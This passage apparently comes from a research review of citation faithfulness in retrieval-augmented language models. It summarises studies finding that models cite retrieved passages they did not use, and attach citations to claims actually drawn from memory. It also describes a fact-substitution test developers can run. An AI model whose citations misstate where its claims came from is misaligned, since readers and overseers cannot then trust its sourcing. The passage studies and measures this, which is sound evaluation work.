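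When the altered document came from an unrelated question, the model cited it 12% of the time. This rose to 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for those it had cited for something else. These figures cover only cases where the new answer repeated the original phrase. They show that matching words can lead the model to cite a document, but the answers didn't necessarily come from memory, because the model could have used a genuine source and also cited the altered one. Van Dort and Heuss found a similar reliance on matching names inside a smaller model.

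A later version of the test produced much lower figures. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used Qwen2.5-7B and required exactly one citation per sentence. They copied four words from the answer into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. The model then switched its citation to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

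The two studies used different models, but their different citation rules may also explain part of the gap. Command R+ could cite the altered document alongside genuine sources, whereas Qwen could cite it only in place of the original. The 57% figure therefore shouldn't be read as a general rate of unfaithful citation.

Khan and Bhuyan also show how easily this kind of test can mislead. In one version, they added the words to passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because they had chosen passages already in use, the model cited them every time even without the added words. With the words added, it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so that high rate doesn't show that the words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only citations for the phrase they had added.

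The researchers then tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None showed a clear improvement in citation. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and its sources, replaced it with a false one throughout the sources, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false fact, it had used the sources. If it gave the original, it must have relied on memory, because the sources no longer contained that fact.

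Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. Among five versions of Qwen2.5, the rate was lowest in the smallest model and highest in the largest. The four largest models in the study attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory. They cited claims from the sources about as often, so readers couldn't spot the claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

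Abbas and colleagues also tried an automatic checker that estimates whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had drawn from memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, it gave those claims higher support scores on average, even though none of the cited passages contained the date in the claim. Searching the passages for the date would have caught these cases. But in ordinary use, the source and the model's memory often agree, and then comparing the claim with the source can't show which one the model used.

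About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers included both the false date from the altered source and the date learned in training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful to a reader than giving either date without comment.

A developer can run a similar test before relying on a system. If a guideline recommends stopping a drug over two weeks, the developer can change this to "three weeks" in a test copy and ask the same question. An answer that still gives two weeks did not take the figure from the document. A small, plausible change is a better guide to how the model will treat a real update, because a large one can make the model answer from memory more often. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.
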